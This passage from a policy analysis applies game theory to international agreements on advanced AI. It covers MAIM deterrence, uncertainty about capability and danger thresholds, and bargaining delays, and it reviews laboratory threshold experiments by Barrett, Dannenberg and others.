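The best-known proposal to apply this reasoning to AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it could succeed. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

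They argue that rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project's makers kept control of their AI, since either outcome could threaten other states' survival. One alarmed rival would be enough to stop the project. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of acting, the chance of sabotage would be 67%. The same calculation applies to a harmless project that several states misunderstand.

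The threatened response would start with spying and covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, and they think the conditions for it already exist. They do not expect states to keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would fear the other's secret work. They think states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force.

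MAIM would therefore be a tacit restraint agreement enforced by preventive action. It also follows Debs and Monteiro's logic, because A does not start a project that B could see and stop. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

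Sabotage destroys less than war, which makes the threat of it easier to believe. But it also gives B a reason to act over smaller shifts in power. If stopping A destroyed only 5% of the prize instead of 20%, a shift of just over five percentage points would meet Powell's condition. His model assumes that a war settles the contest permanently, whereas sabotage might only delay A for a few months. B would then have to keep sabotaging A, and A might retaliate each time.

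#### Where to draw the line

Deterrence works only if A knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. The clearest danger sign in their account is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research.

But if a laboratory automates its research gradually, there may be no obvious moment when the recursion begins. If B plans to attack when AI does 90% of the work and A thinks the limit is 99%, A can provoke an attack without meaning to. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining these limits among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which require continual adjustment instead of a single technical solution. They also hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help those states decide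 which projects to leave alone.

#### Whether B can see the project in time

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is fairly easy. They suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's projects without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative.

Even good intelligence about a rival's project may arrive too late. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that an intelligence recursion that made progress ten times as fast could fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, six months of ordinary work would take about 18 days. If B needed six months to discover the project and act, as in the opening example, it would have to act well before the recursion began. It would therefore have to attack on weaker evidence, and the Bas and Coe model shows how easily a state in that position can attack too soon.

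#### What happens if the target is hard to reach

Deterrence by sabotage is easiest when a project depends on a few large data centres. B would struggle to find everything it had to disable if A spread its work across many sites or needed only a small, hidden cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that insiders and hackers could still damage a well-protected project, and that rivals could threaten targets unrelated to AI. But such threats could turn a dispute over one project into a much wider conflict.

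A could also make its data centres harder to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in mutual deterrence, because it would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race would. But they warn that AI might help its owners prevent covert sabotage and cyberattacks. A missile strike would then be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They say building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable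 to the other.

Such an agreement would be hard to reconcile with another part of their strategy, which is for AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists cannot steal powerful models. Many of the same precautions would make it harder for a foreign government to spy on a project or sabotage it. B could not easily tell whether A was protecting its models from thieves or preparing to cross the threshold.

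## What uncertainty about the threshold does to an early agreement

Rivals who sign an agreement early don't know how far away the threshold is, although the arguments about timing so far have assumed that they do. This uncertainty lowers the temptation to cheat near an advantage threshold but creates some temptation years earlier. It also weakens the fear that keeps rivals away from a danger threshold.

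### A lower peak and a longer temptation

Suppose B always stops a breach after exactly six months, and A again gets 100 for crossing first and −10 for being stopped. If A knows that it is 24 months from the threshold, cheating is bound to fail and is worth −10. Now suppose A knows only that the distance is somewhere between 0 and 48 months, with every value equally likely. The average is still 24 months, but there is a 12.5% chance that the threshold is less than six months away. A's expected gain from cheating is:

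0.125 × 100 − 0.875 × 10 = 3.75

When A is closer to the threshold, uncertainty has the opposite effect and makes breaking the agreement less attractive. If A knows that it is five months away, it is sure to succeed and gains 100. If the distance could be anything from 0 to 10 months, A has a 60% chance of success and its expected gain falls to 56.

| Average distance | Gain from cheating if A knows the distance | Gain if it could be anything from 0 to twice the average |
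|---|---|---|
| 48 months | −10 | −3 |
| 33 months | −10 | 0 |
| 24 months | −10 | 4 |
| 12 months | −10 | 18 |
| 5 months | 100 | 56 |

When A is uncertain, it therefore starts to gain from cheating when the threshold is an average of 33 months away, instead of six. This happens only because the range includes very short distances. If A were sure that the threshold was between 12 and 36 months away, the average would again be 24 months, but cheating would always fail. A government's best guess about the date may therefore matter less than how seriously it takes the possibility that the threshold is very close.

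Penalties also deter a party more effectively when it doesn't know how far away the threshold is. If A knows that it will cross the threshold in five months and that B needs six to respond, no penalty can deter A. If A is uncertain and the threshold is on average 12 months away, A has only a 25% chance of crossing it before B responds, and any penalty above about 33 makes cheating a loss on average.

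The lower peak depends on the fixed response time. If B instead has the same chance of stopping the breach every month, as in the small model, uncertainty raises the temptation at every distance. At a known distance of 12 months, A's expected gain is 0. If the distance is equally likely to be 6 or 18 months, A's expected gain is the average of 23 and −7, which is 8. A gains more from a threshold six months closer than it loses from one six months further away, because the curve is convex and gets steeper as the threshold approaches.

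With a fixed response time, however, the gain is at its maximum anywhere within six months of the threshold, so uncertainty can only reduce it there. Real detection is probably somewhere between these cases. If a breach is hard to spot at first and easier later, uncertainty increases the temptation when the threshold is far off and reduces it when the threshold is near.

### No last moment to reason back from

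Rivals broke their agreement early through backward induction, because each could foresee when the other would cheat. Not knowing when the threshold will arrive can prevent this. In an earlier example, a side that cheated gained 50 at once but ended an agreement worth 2 a month, and each side valued every month 2% less than the one before.

Suppose both sides know that somebody will cross the threshold in exactly 60 months. The agreement is worth about 69 at the start, which seems enough to deter cheating. But with 35 months left it is worth slightly less than 50, so both sides can see that it will fail by then. They therefore stop counting the benefits after that date, which reduces the agreement's value at the start to about 39, and it fails immediately.

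Now suppose there is a 1 in 60 chance each month that somebody crosses the threshold. The average wait is still 60 months, but the agreement is worth about 53 in every month that it survives, so neither side would ever rather cheat.

The margin is small, because a monthly chance of 1 in 50 would reduce the value to about 48. If both sides expect permitted progress to raise the chance to that level by next year, they again have a date from which to reason backward. An unknown date therefore protects an agreement best when new evidence about the threshold arrives slowly.

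Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks such end-of-game effects have little practical importance in treaties. They depend on the final date being common knowledge, meaning each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A small change, such as doubt about the date, can eliminate them.

But uncertainty about the threshold gives little protection to two rivals who each expect the other to cheat soon. In the small model, where the other side loses 50 if a breach succeeds, going first becomes better than going second just under 14 months from the threshold when the distance is known. If the distance could be anything from 0 to twice the average, going first becomes better at an average distance of about 40 months. Shared suspicion could therefore end an agreement much earlier than if everyone knew the date.

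### When nobody knows where the danger starts

States also fear a danger threshold less when they don't know where it is. A state that crosses a known threshold is certain to cause disaster, but when nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, each further step adds only a little risk, and a state may decide that the step is worth taking.

Suppose ten states have agreed to do no dangerous AI work. Each unit of this work would earn 4 for the state that does it, and no state can do more than ten units. If the states' combined total reaches an unknown threshold, a disaster strikes and every state loses 100. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *R* units.

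If the other nine states hold back, one unit of work by A raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*. This costs A an expected 100/*R*, so A holds back when:

100/*R* > 4, or *R* < 25

In general, the dividing line is the cost of the disaster divided by the gain from one more unit.

If *R* is 20, the states are in a stag hunt. A unit gives A a benefit of 4 and an expected harm of 5, so A holds back as long as the others do. If the others have already made disaster certain, A can join in without adding to its expected harm.

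If *R* is 50, the harm to A from each unit is only 2, so A does all ten units whatever the others do. Every other state does the same. The total reaches 100 units, disaster is certain, and each state ends up with 40 − 100 = −60 instead of the 0 it could have had. The states are now in a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is just as bad as before.

The economist Scott Barrett developed this argument for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). In his model, countries choose how far to cut emissions, and a catastrophe follows if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. When they know the threshold and the catastrophe is bad enough, a treaty needs no other enforcement, because any country that cut less than its share would trigger the catastrophe and suffer from it.

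Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, give a simpler version of the ten-state example, with the same kind of dividing line. A catastrophe costs each player 15. The most expensive cuts cost a player 1 a unit and return 0.05, for a net cost of 0.95. The dividing line is therefore a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units.

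Barrett's main example has 20 countries, and each further cut costs more than the last. The table shows how large each country's loss from a catastrophe must be before the countries will eliminate the risk.

| Total cuts needed to avoid catastrophe | Loss that makes this worthwhile for the whole group | Loss that keeps each country to its share, as printed | The same loss, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
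| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| Between 500 and 700 | 113 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| Between 450 and 750 | 153 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

The printed figures in the third column appear to be too high. When the range is 590 to 610, each country has to cut 30.5 units to make the group safe. Cutting the last unit costs a country a net 29.5 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so the country makes that cut if the catastrophe would cost it at least 590. Barrett's own formula for what each country would choose gives the same answer.

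According to the printed table, even slight doubt about the threshold is enough to undermine restraint. The recalculated figures rise roughly in line with the width of the range of possible thresholds, so states in an AI agreement could tolerate some doubt. For wide ranges, Barrett's conclusion still holds that doubt barely changes what the group should do but greatly weakens each country's reason to do its part.

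Uncertainty about the threshold can make the group want more caution while its members deliver less. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), fully cooperating countries would cut emissions enough to be safe even if the threshold were at the worst end of the range. The MIRI team chose a low compute cap for a similar reason. But the further the cap is below most estimates of the dangerous level, the easier it is for a state to believe that a slightly larger training run would be harmless.

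#### How bad the disaster would be, and how many rivals there are

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster has no such effect in Barrett's model. If a state cares only about the average loss, a loss that is equally likely to be 50 or 150 deters it as much as a certain loss of 100. This result applies only when the rivals share the same uncertainty.

A terrible enough disaster could also deter rivals when the range of possible thresholds is very wide. In the ten-state example, a state that put the loss at 10,000 instead of 100 would hold back for any range up to 2,500 units. The economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme case, in which the possible losses are so large that a policy to reduce the risk has infinite expected value. Barrett points out that every country would then act without a treaty. He avoids this result by assuming that a loss twice as large is only twice as bad. People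 who fear human extinction from AI might reject that assumption, but restraint depends on whether governments reject it too.

One advantage AI has over climate change is that fewer states are at the frontier. With ten states, restraint is best for the group up to a range of 250 units but is in each state's own interest only up to 25. With two states, the first figure falls to 50, so they face a prisoner's dilemma over a much narrower span. Barrett also finds that when countries know the threshold, up to three of them can sustain full cooperation even where each would be tempted to cut less. Leaving is unattractive because the others would then give up too, and catastrophe would follow.

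Better evidence about a danger threshold could reduce uncertainty enough for rivals to cooperate again. Barrett cautions that scientific warning signs can miss a threshold or suggest one that does not exist, and that they appear only when the threshold is close. With AI, better evidence could also divide the rivals. If a test showed that fully automated research was a few months away, one government might hold back out of fear while another might decide that this was the moment to cheat.

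### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals may also be unsure which of them will reach the threshold first. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this kind of ignorance a *veil of uncertainty*. People who cannot tell how a lasting rule will affect them have reason to choose one that treats everybody fairly. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to negotiations between states.

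Suppose a race is worth 60 to the winner and −100 to the loser, and an agreement is worth 0 to both. If A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, each expects −20 from a race, so both sign. A will prefer to race if it later learns that its chance of winning is above 62.5%. At 80%, for example, A expects 28 from racing and wants to leave, while B expects −68 and needs the agreement more than before.

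Barrett reasons similarly about who joins a treaty. A country might do best by staying out while the others did the work. But before countries know which of them would get to stay out, they all prefer a treaty that includes everyone.

The agreement can survive even if A discovers that it is ahead. B would give up as much as 68 to avoid a race, and A needs only 28 to stay, so the two could agree on new terms. Fearon observes that states often reopen bargains when their relative power changes, and that some international agreements schedule renegotiations for this reason. But if A's lead keeps growing, B cannot be sure that it won't have to make further concessions.

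Uncertainty about who would win helps an early agreement most when the rivals recognize it, rather than holding mistaken beliefs about their chances. If A and B each believe they have a 65% chance of winning, each expects a payoff of 4 from a race and refuses to sign, although their estimates add up to 130% and so can't both be right. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, warns that governments may interpret the same uncertainty very differently, so that one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

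The United States and China already have some evidence about which of them would cross the threshold first. The MIRI team put the American lead at about six months, and both governments can see who has more advanced chips. But if the threshold may be many years away, they may not be able to infer much from a six-month lead. Their uncertainty is therefore greatest when the threshold is distant and progress is unpredictable, and a few months of rapid progress by one side could remove it.

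### Why a long future slows the bargaining

Rivals may be slow to sign an early agreement even if it is attractive. Fearon explains that states have to choose between possible agreements before they face the problem of cheating. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more they have to lose by breaking it, but also the more they have to gain by holding out for better terms.

In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. They hold out until one concedes. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is:

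(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are what the first state would get each year from its better and worse deals, and the second state would get 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Without an agreement, the states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year. They discount the future at rate *r*.

Fearon gives an example in which the winner of the bargaining gets 1 a year, the loser gets 0, and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. To see the effect on enforcement, suppose a state that cheats gains 50 a year until the other side detects the breach, and the agreement then collapses for good. The last column gives the longest detection time at which the state with the worse deal would still comply.

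| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection time the agreement can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | 57 months |
| 5% | 2 years | 23 months |
| 10% | 1 year | 11 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 6 months |

An uncertain threshold has the same effect as a higher discount rate if crossing it ends both the benefits of the agreement and the costs of doing without one. Suppose two governments discount the future at 5% a year but see a 15% yearly chance that somebody will cross the threshold, which makes their effective rate 20%. They settle in six months instead of two years, but the agreement can survive only if violations are detected within about six months, instead of 23 months. Fear that the threshold is near can therefore help diplomats sign an agreement but make it much harder to keep.

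Negotiating while the threshold still seems distant is difficult because governments that expect the terms to bind them for decades have good reason to argue over every detail, such as which chips count and who inspects whom.

Fearon sees this behaviour in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to pay for an arms race in the hope of better terms later.

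Other scholars have concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any deal the Soviet Union would accept. Verification was also a real obstacle, because the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Serious bargaining began in the 1960s over limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory, such as a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Later, the two sides bargained over missiles that satellites could count. Fearon argues that the hardest questions in those talks were about the terms, such as which missiles to count.

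Trade talks suggest that a firm deadline can break such a deadlock. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several deadlines pass. A known AI threshold might serve as a firm deadline, but if the threshold is uncertain, governments can easily put off a deal.

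Fearon's result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. When states can offer any compromise, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. His examples also come from negotiations that states took seriously. States are less likely to take negotiations seriously if they think nobody could enforce a deal, so the examples cannot show whether bargaining or cheating is the larger obstacle overall.

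### When one side knows that the threshold is near

Uncertainty is most dangerous to an agreement when only one side has it. Suppose both states initially think the threshold is 0 to 48 months away, and B needs six months to respond. A then learns from its own laboratories that the threshold is five months away. Cheating is now worth 100 to A, while B still thinks it is worth 3.75.

A also has a strong reason to keep the news secret. If B found out, it might put its inspectors and cyber forces on alert and cut its response time to four months. The value of a breach would then fall from 100 to −10.

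Heavier penalties do not solve this problem. If the penalty for a failed breach rises from 10 to 20, an uninformed A expects a payoff of −5 from cheating, so it complies. But an A that can measure its distance from the threshold will wait until it is less than six months away and then cheat, because its breach will succeed and it will avoid the penalty.

If B is confident that A knows how far it is from the threshold and would cheat as soon as it was close enough, A's continued compliance suggests that it is not close yet. But if B needs four months to notice a breach, A's apparent compliance today shows only that A had probably not started one as of four months ago.

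AI companies are likely to have this kind of private knowledge, because they can measure how much each new model speeds up their own research. A's assurances about such measurements would be weak evidence, since A would say the threshold was far away whether or not it was.

#### Whether openness makes a race safer

Rivals could reduce this uncertainty by sharing more information about their capabilities. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that doing so can make an open race either safer or more dangerous. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each starts with a level of capability set by chance, then decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, which may cause a disaster that harms both states.

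The outcome depends on how *decisive* a small lead is. In an indecisive race, luck often lets the weaker state win, so cutting corners gains little. The next table applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas to a perfectly decisive race, where the better-performing state always wins. It assumes that losing safely is worth a tenth as much as winning safely.

| What the states know | Chance of disaster if capabilities range from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster if they range from 0 to 2 |
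|---|---|---|
| Neither knows even its own capability | 44% | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 65% | 30% |
| Each knows both | 63% | 38% |

States that do not know their own capability take the fewest risks, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which give up safety because they expect a stronger rival. When both capabilities are public, a state that is far ahead can be careful, but one whose capability is only 0.09 higher than its rival's chooses so little safety that deployment leads to disaster 90% of the time.

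Public information is more dangerous than secrecy when small leads are decisive and capabilities vary widely. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy becomes more dangerous than public information as small leads become less decisive.

Better information about a rival's progress can either prevent a race or start one. In the late 1950s the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile programme and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented that rush. But the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in a race it could still hope to win. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little urgency until then, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

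Knowledge about the technology can have the same effect as knowledge about a rival. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important work on nuclear fission. American scientists started to conceal their results as success came to look likely, and by 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible. American spending on the project then rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that states give up caution when they expect effort to bring victory. The war also explains much of this change, since scientists had good reason to hide weapons research from Germany.

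Their model contains no agreement to break, so it cannot show whether openness would keep rivals from defecting, only what might follow if they did. Inspections that reveal each side's exact capabilities could help catch a breach, but they could also show two closely matched rivals that a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race. Reporting only whether each side had obeyed the cap would avoid some of that danger, but then B could not tell how close A had come to the threshold while staying under the cap.

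## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Theory predicts that rivals who don't know where a danger threshold lies will cross it, even if they would all be better off stopping before it. Economists have tested this on students playing for real money. Groups usually avoided a shared loss when they knew the threshold. In most experiments they failed more often when they didn't know it, though the size of the effect varied widely. There is much less evidence about what people do when the first to cross the threshold wins a prize.

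### A loss that a group can avoid together

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a larger sum, usually €15.

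Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Then they all chose at the same time. In some versions, a computerised spinning wheel afterwards set the threshold, the loss or both.

| Chips needed | Loss for each student | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
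| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought fewer than 100 chips and so were certain to lose. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding the loss, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

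The payments explain the difference. If the group needs 150 chips and everyone else buys 15, a student who buys none saves €6 but gives up €0.75 of the return on chips and causes the €15 loss, ending up €9.75 worse off. If the threshold is instead anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone else buys 20, a student who buys only ten saves €10 and gives up €0.50 of the return. The risk of the loss rises by ten percentage points, which costs the student €1.50 on average, so the student ends up €8 better off on average.

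Even with the uncertain threshold, each member of a fully cooperative group would have taken home €30, compared with €20 if all ten had bought only the cheap chips and suffered the loss.

Promises also became less reliable. When students knew the threshold, 98% of them gave at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one student who gave far less. When they did not know it and the loss was €15, they proposed a higher total, 166 chips on average instead of 152, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. In a follow-up questionnaire, students said they used proposals to motivate others. Rivals who declare ambitious limits on AI while the threshold is uncertain may also be trying to motivate each other.

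### How precisely a group has to know the threshold

In Barrett's theory, cooperation in this game should fail once the range exceeds 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2014 with five ranges, all centred on 150. The third column below shows what a student would gain by withholding one expensive chip from a group that was otherwise sure to be safe.

| Chips needed | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Gain from withholding one chip | Students who gave at least their pledge |
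|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | −€14.05 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | −€0.55 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | €0.20 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | €0.45 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | €0.80 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, six groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. As the theory predicts, cooperation collapsed when a student who withheld a chip gained 20 cents instead of losing 55 cents.

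The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 so closely that they appear to come from the same groups. The test therefore adds three new ranges but does not independently replicate the original finding. The dividing line is also hard to use outside the laboratory, because it depends on how much each player would lose in a disaster. The students could read this amount in their instructions, but governments would have to guess it for AI.

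### When even the odds are unknown

The spinning wheel made every possible threshold equally likely. With AI, nobody knows even the odds, a situation economists call *ambiguity*. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared the two kinds of uncertainty using 180 students in groups of six.

Each student started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. Everyone could see what the others had given. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was €120, while others knew it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. In the ambiguous version, another student had set the odds by filling in a grid without knowing what it was for, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the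 result.

Every group that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty made contributions more erratic and generally lower, and ambiguity did the most damage. The earlier working paper, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, describes five versions with 300 students and counts how many groups gave at least €120:

- All ten groups did so when they knew the threshold.
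- Four of 20 did so when they knew only the odds.
- One of 20 did so when the odds were ambiguous.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much uncertainty harmed cooperation. With 13 equally likely thresholds, a group could be sure of reaching the threshold only by giving all its money. The best plan for the group was to give about €100 and accept a 54% risk of missing the threshold. A group that gave less than €120 may therefore still have been cooperating.

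How a group started mattered more under uncertainty. In one ambiguous version, the group that gave least contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that gave most contributed €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early action and fair sharing help groups cope with uncertainty. Of the players, 31% said they had cut their contributions after seeing others give little.

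Generous groups would start high and finish high anyway, so these figures cannot prove that a good start causes later success. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that offers better evidence, because its software made three players in each group give the maximum in the first three rounds and the other three give nothing. Groups tended to keep this unequal pattern once they could choose freely, and they avoided the loss much more often if players could announce new pledges. The experiment supports only part of the argument because its threshold was known.

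### Groups that cooperated despite uncertainty

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran a similar game with 580 students in Vienna and got a different result. Groups of ten again exchanged proposals and pledges, and failure again cost each student €15. In half the versions, only the group's total mattered, as in Magdeburg. In the other half, called *weakest link*, every member had to reach the threshold.

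The table shows the average chance of avoiding the loss. The wide range corresponds to 100 to 200 tokens for the group and the narrow one to 140 to 160.

| What has to reach the threshold | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's total | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Every member's contribution | 90% | 46% | 15% |

When only the total counted, uncertainty had no statistically significant effect. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but a collapse like the one in Magdeburg would have been obvious.

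Carlsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: their students mostly kept their pledges, and had not played practice rounds. The Magdeburg students had played five, in which they could see how others behaved. Carlsson and colleagues are not sure why this should matter so much.

The price of tokens may be another reason. An expensive token cost €0.50 in Vienna and €1 in Magdeburg. The lower price raises the dividing line from a range of about 16 to about 33, so theory predicts that cooperation will survive with the narrow range of 20. With the wide range, withholding a token was still profitable, but it gained a student only €0.30 instead of €0.80. The Vienna results may therefore contradict the theory less than they seem to, and they suggest that restraint can survive considerable uncertainty when it costs little.

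The weakest-link version is closer to a danger threshold in AI. If one developer builds a system that nobody can control, the others' caution does not help. When students in Vienna knew the threshold, 99% gave enough. When they knew only that it lay within the wide range, the average contribution hardly changed, but 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens, and the rest of the group could not make up for them.

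If 83% of players give at least 15 tokens, ten players drawn at random will all do so only 16% of the time, but two players will both do so 69% of the time. An agreement between two leading states might therefore survive a level of unreliability that would break an agreement among ten states.

Exchanging messages also helped. Before they could do so, only 30% of groups reached a known threshold, both when the total counted and when every member had to do enough. With messages, 60% succeeded when the total counted and 90% when every member had to do enough. With the wide range, messages raised the average chance of success from 37% to 50% when the total counted, and from 2% to 15% when every member had to do enough.

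Older experiments also gave mixed results. According to the review by Dannenberg and colleagues, one found that uncertainty about the threshold could increase contributions when avoiding failure was valuable enough, and another found that moderate uncertainty could be beneficial. A third found that uncertainty helped when the average threshold was high and hurt when it was low. Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing only gradual damage.

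### Whether a warning restores cooperation

AI developers may learn more about a threshold as they approach it, for example from tests of how well a model does research. Hurlstone and colleagues examined whether such a warning comes in time to help. In their experiment, 240 people at an Australian university played the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each.

At first, most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, an unexpected announcement narrowed the range for some of them.

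| What the group knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The vague warning had little effect. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the evidence that it helped groups avoid the loss is weaker. If it had no effect on their chances, an improvement this large would still occur about one time in six.

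The 42% in the second row is also less of a failure than it looks, because a group that acted as a single careful player would have given about $107 and had only a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty hurt groups here mainly by making safety expensive, whereas in Magdeburg it led people to give far less than was best for the group.

After the precise warning, a total of $132, or $22 from each of the six players, would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Suppose the group's total is $130 and a player who has given $20 considers adding the last $2. Allowing for the lower risk, this would cost the player about 50 cents on average, but it would be worth about $1.35 to each of the other five. Even with good information, rivals may stop within the danger zone because each saves a little by leaving the last step to somebody else.

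#### When the threshold turns out to be closer

A warning can also show that the threshold is nearer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 adults recruited online, who played in groups of five and each started with 40 tokens, worth £20.

When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, uncertainty about it did little harm. All 25 groups that knew the threshold reached it. Of the groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150, 80% gave at least 100, and contributions were not significantly lower than in the groups that knew the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier experiments of this kind.

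When groups knew the threshold was 150, only 64% reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 28% gave at least 150. This is the reverse of the older finding that uncertainty helps when the average threshold is high.

A higher threshold leaves players with less to protect. When the threshold was 150 tokens, a player who contributed a fair share kept 10, while one who contributed nothing and suffered the loss kept 4. When the threshold was 100, a player who contributed a fair share kept 20. Fear of disaster may similarly lead states to keep to a modest limit on AI, but not to one that requires them to give up most of what they hoped to gain from it.

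Two other sets of groups believed for five rounds that the threshold was between 50 and 150. One set then learned that it was between 135 and 165, and the other that it was between 145 and 155. Both warnings made people give much more. But only 28% of groups reached 150 after the less precise warning and 36% after the more precise one. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

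Part of the problem was that a group could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so any group that had given fewer than 50 by the halfway point could no longer reach 150. This limit makes sense for climate change, because past emissions stay in the atmosphere. But an AI developer can still stop the day before it would cross a danger threshold, so a late warning may be more useful for AI, unless the danger comes from systems that already exist.

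### Adding a prize for the player who breaks ranks

In all these games, a player who broke a promise saved some money but won nothing from the others. With an advantage threshold, the player could also gain at the others' expense. When the Magdeburg students knew the threshold, a student who bought no chips while the others cooperated was €9.75 worse off. If the experimenters had also paid such a student €10, breaking the agreement would have been profitable even though the threshold was known. The high success rates with known thresholds are therefore evidence only about danger thresholds.

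The stakes and the players also differed from those in an AI agreement. A Magdeburg student could lose at most €20 to the shared disaster. Governments have far more at stake and can take advice for months before deciding. Players in each experiment usually started with equal resources. They always had the same information about the threshold, so no experiment included a leader that secretly knew the threshold was close.

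Experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma more closely resemble a breach of an AI agreement, because a player gains by cheating while the other cooperates. If both players know which round is last, backward induction implies that they should cheat from the beginning.

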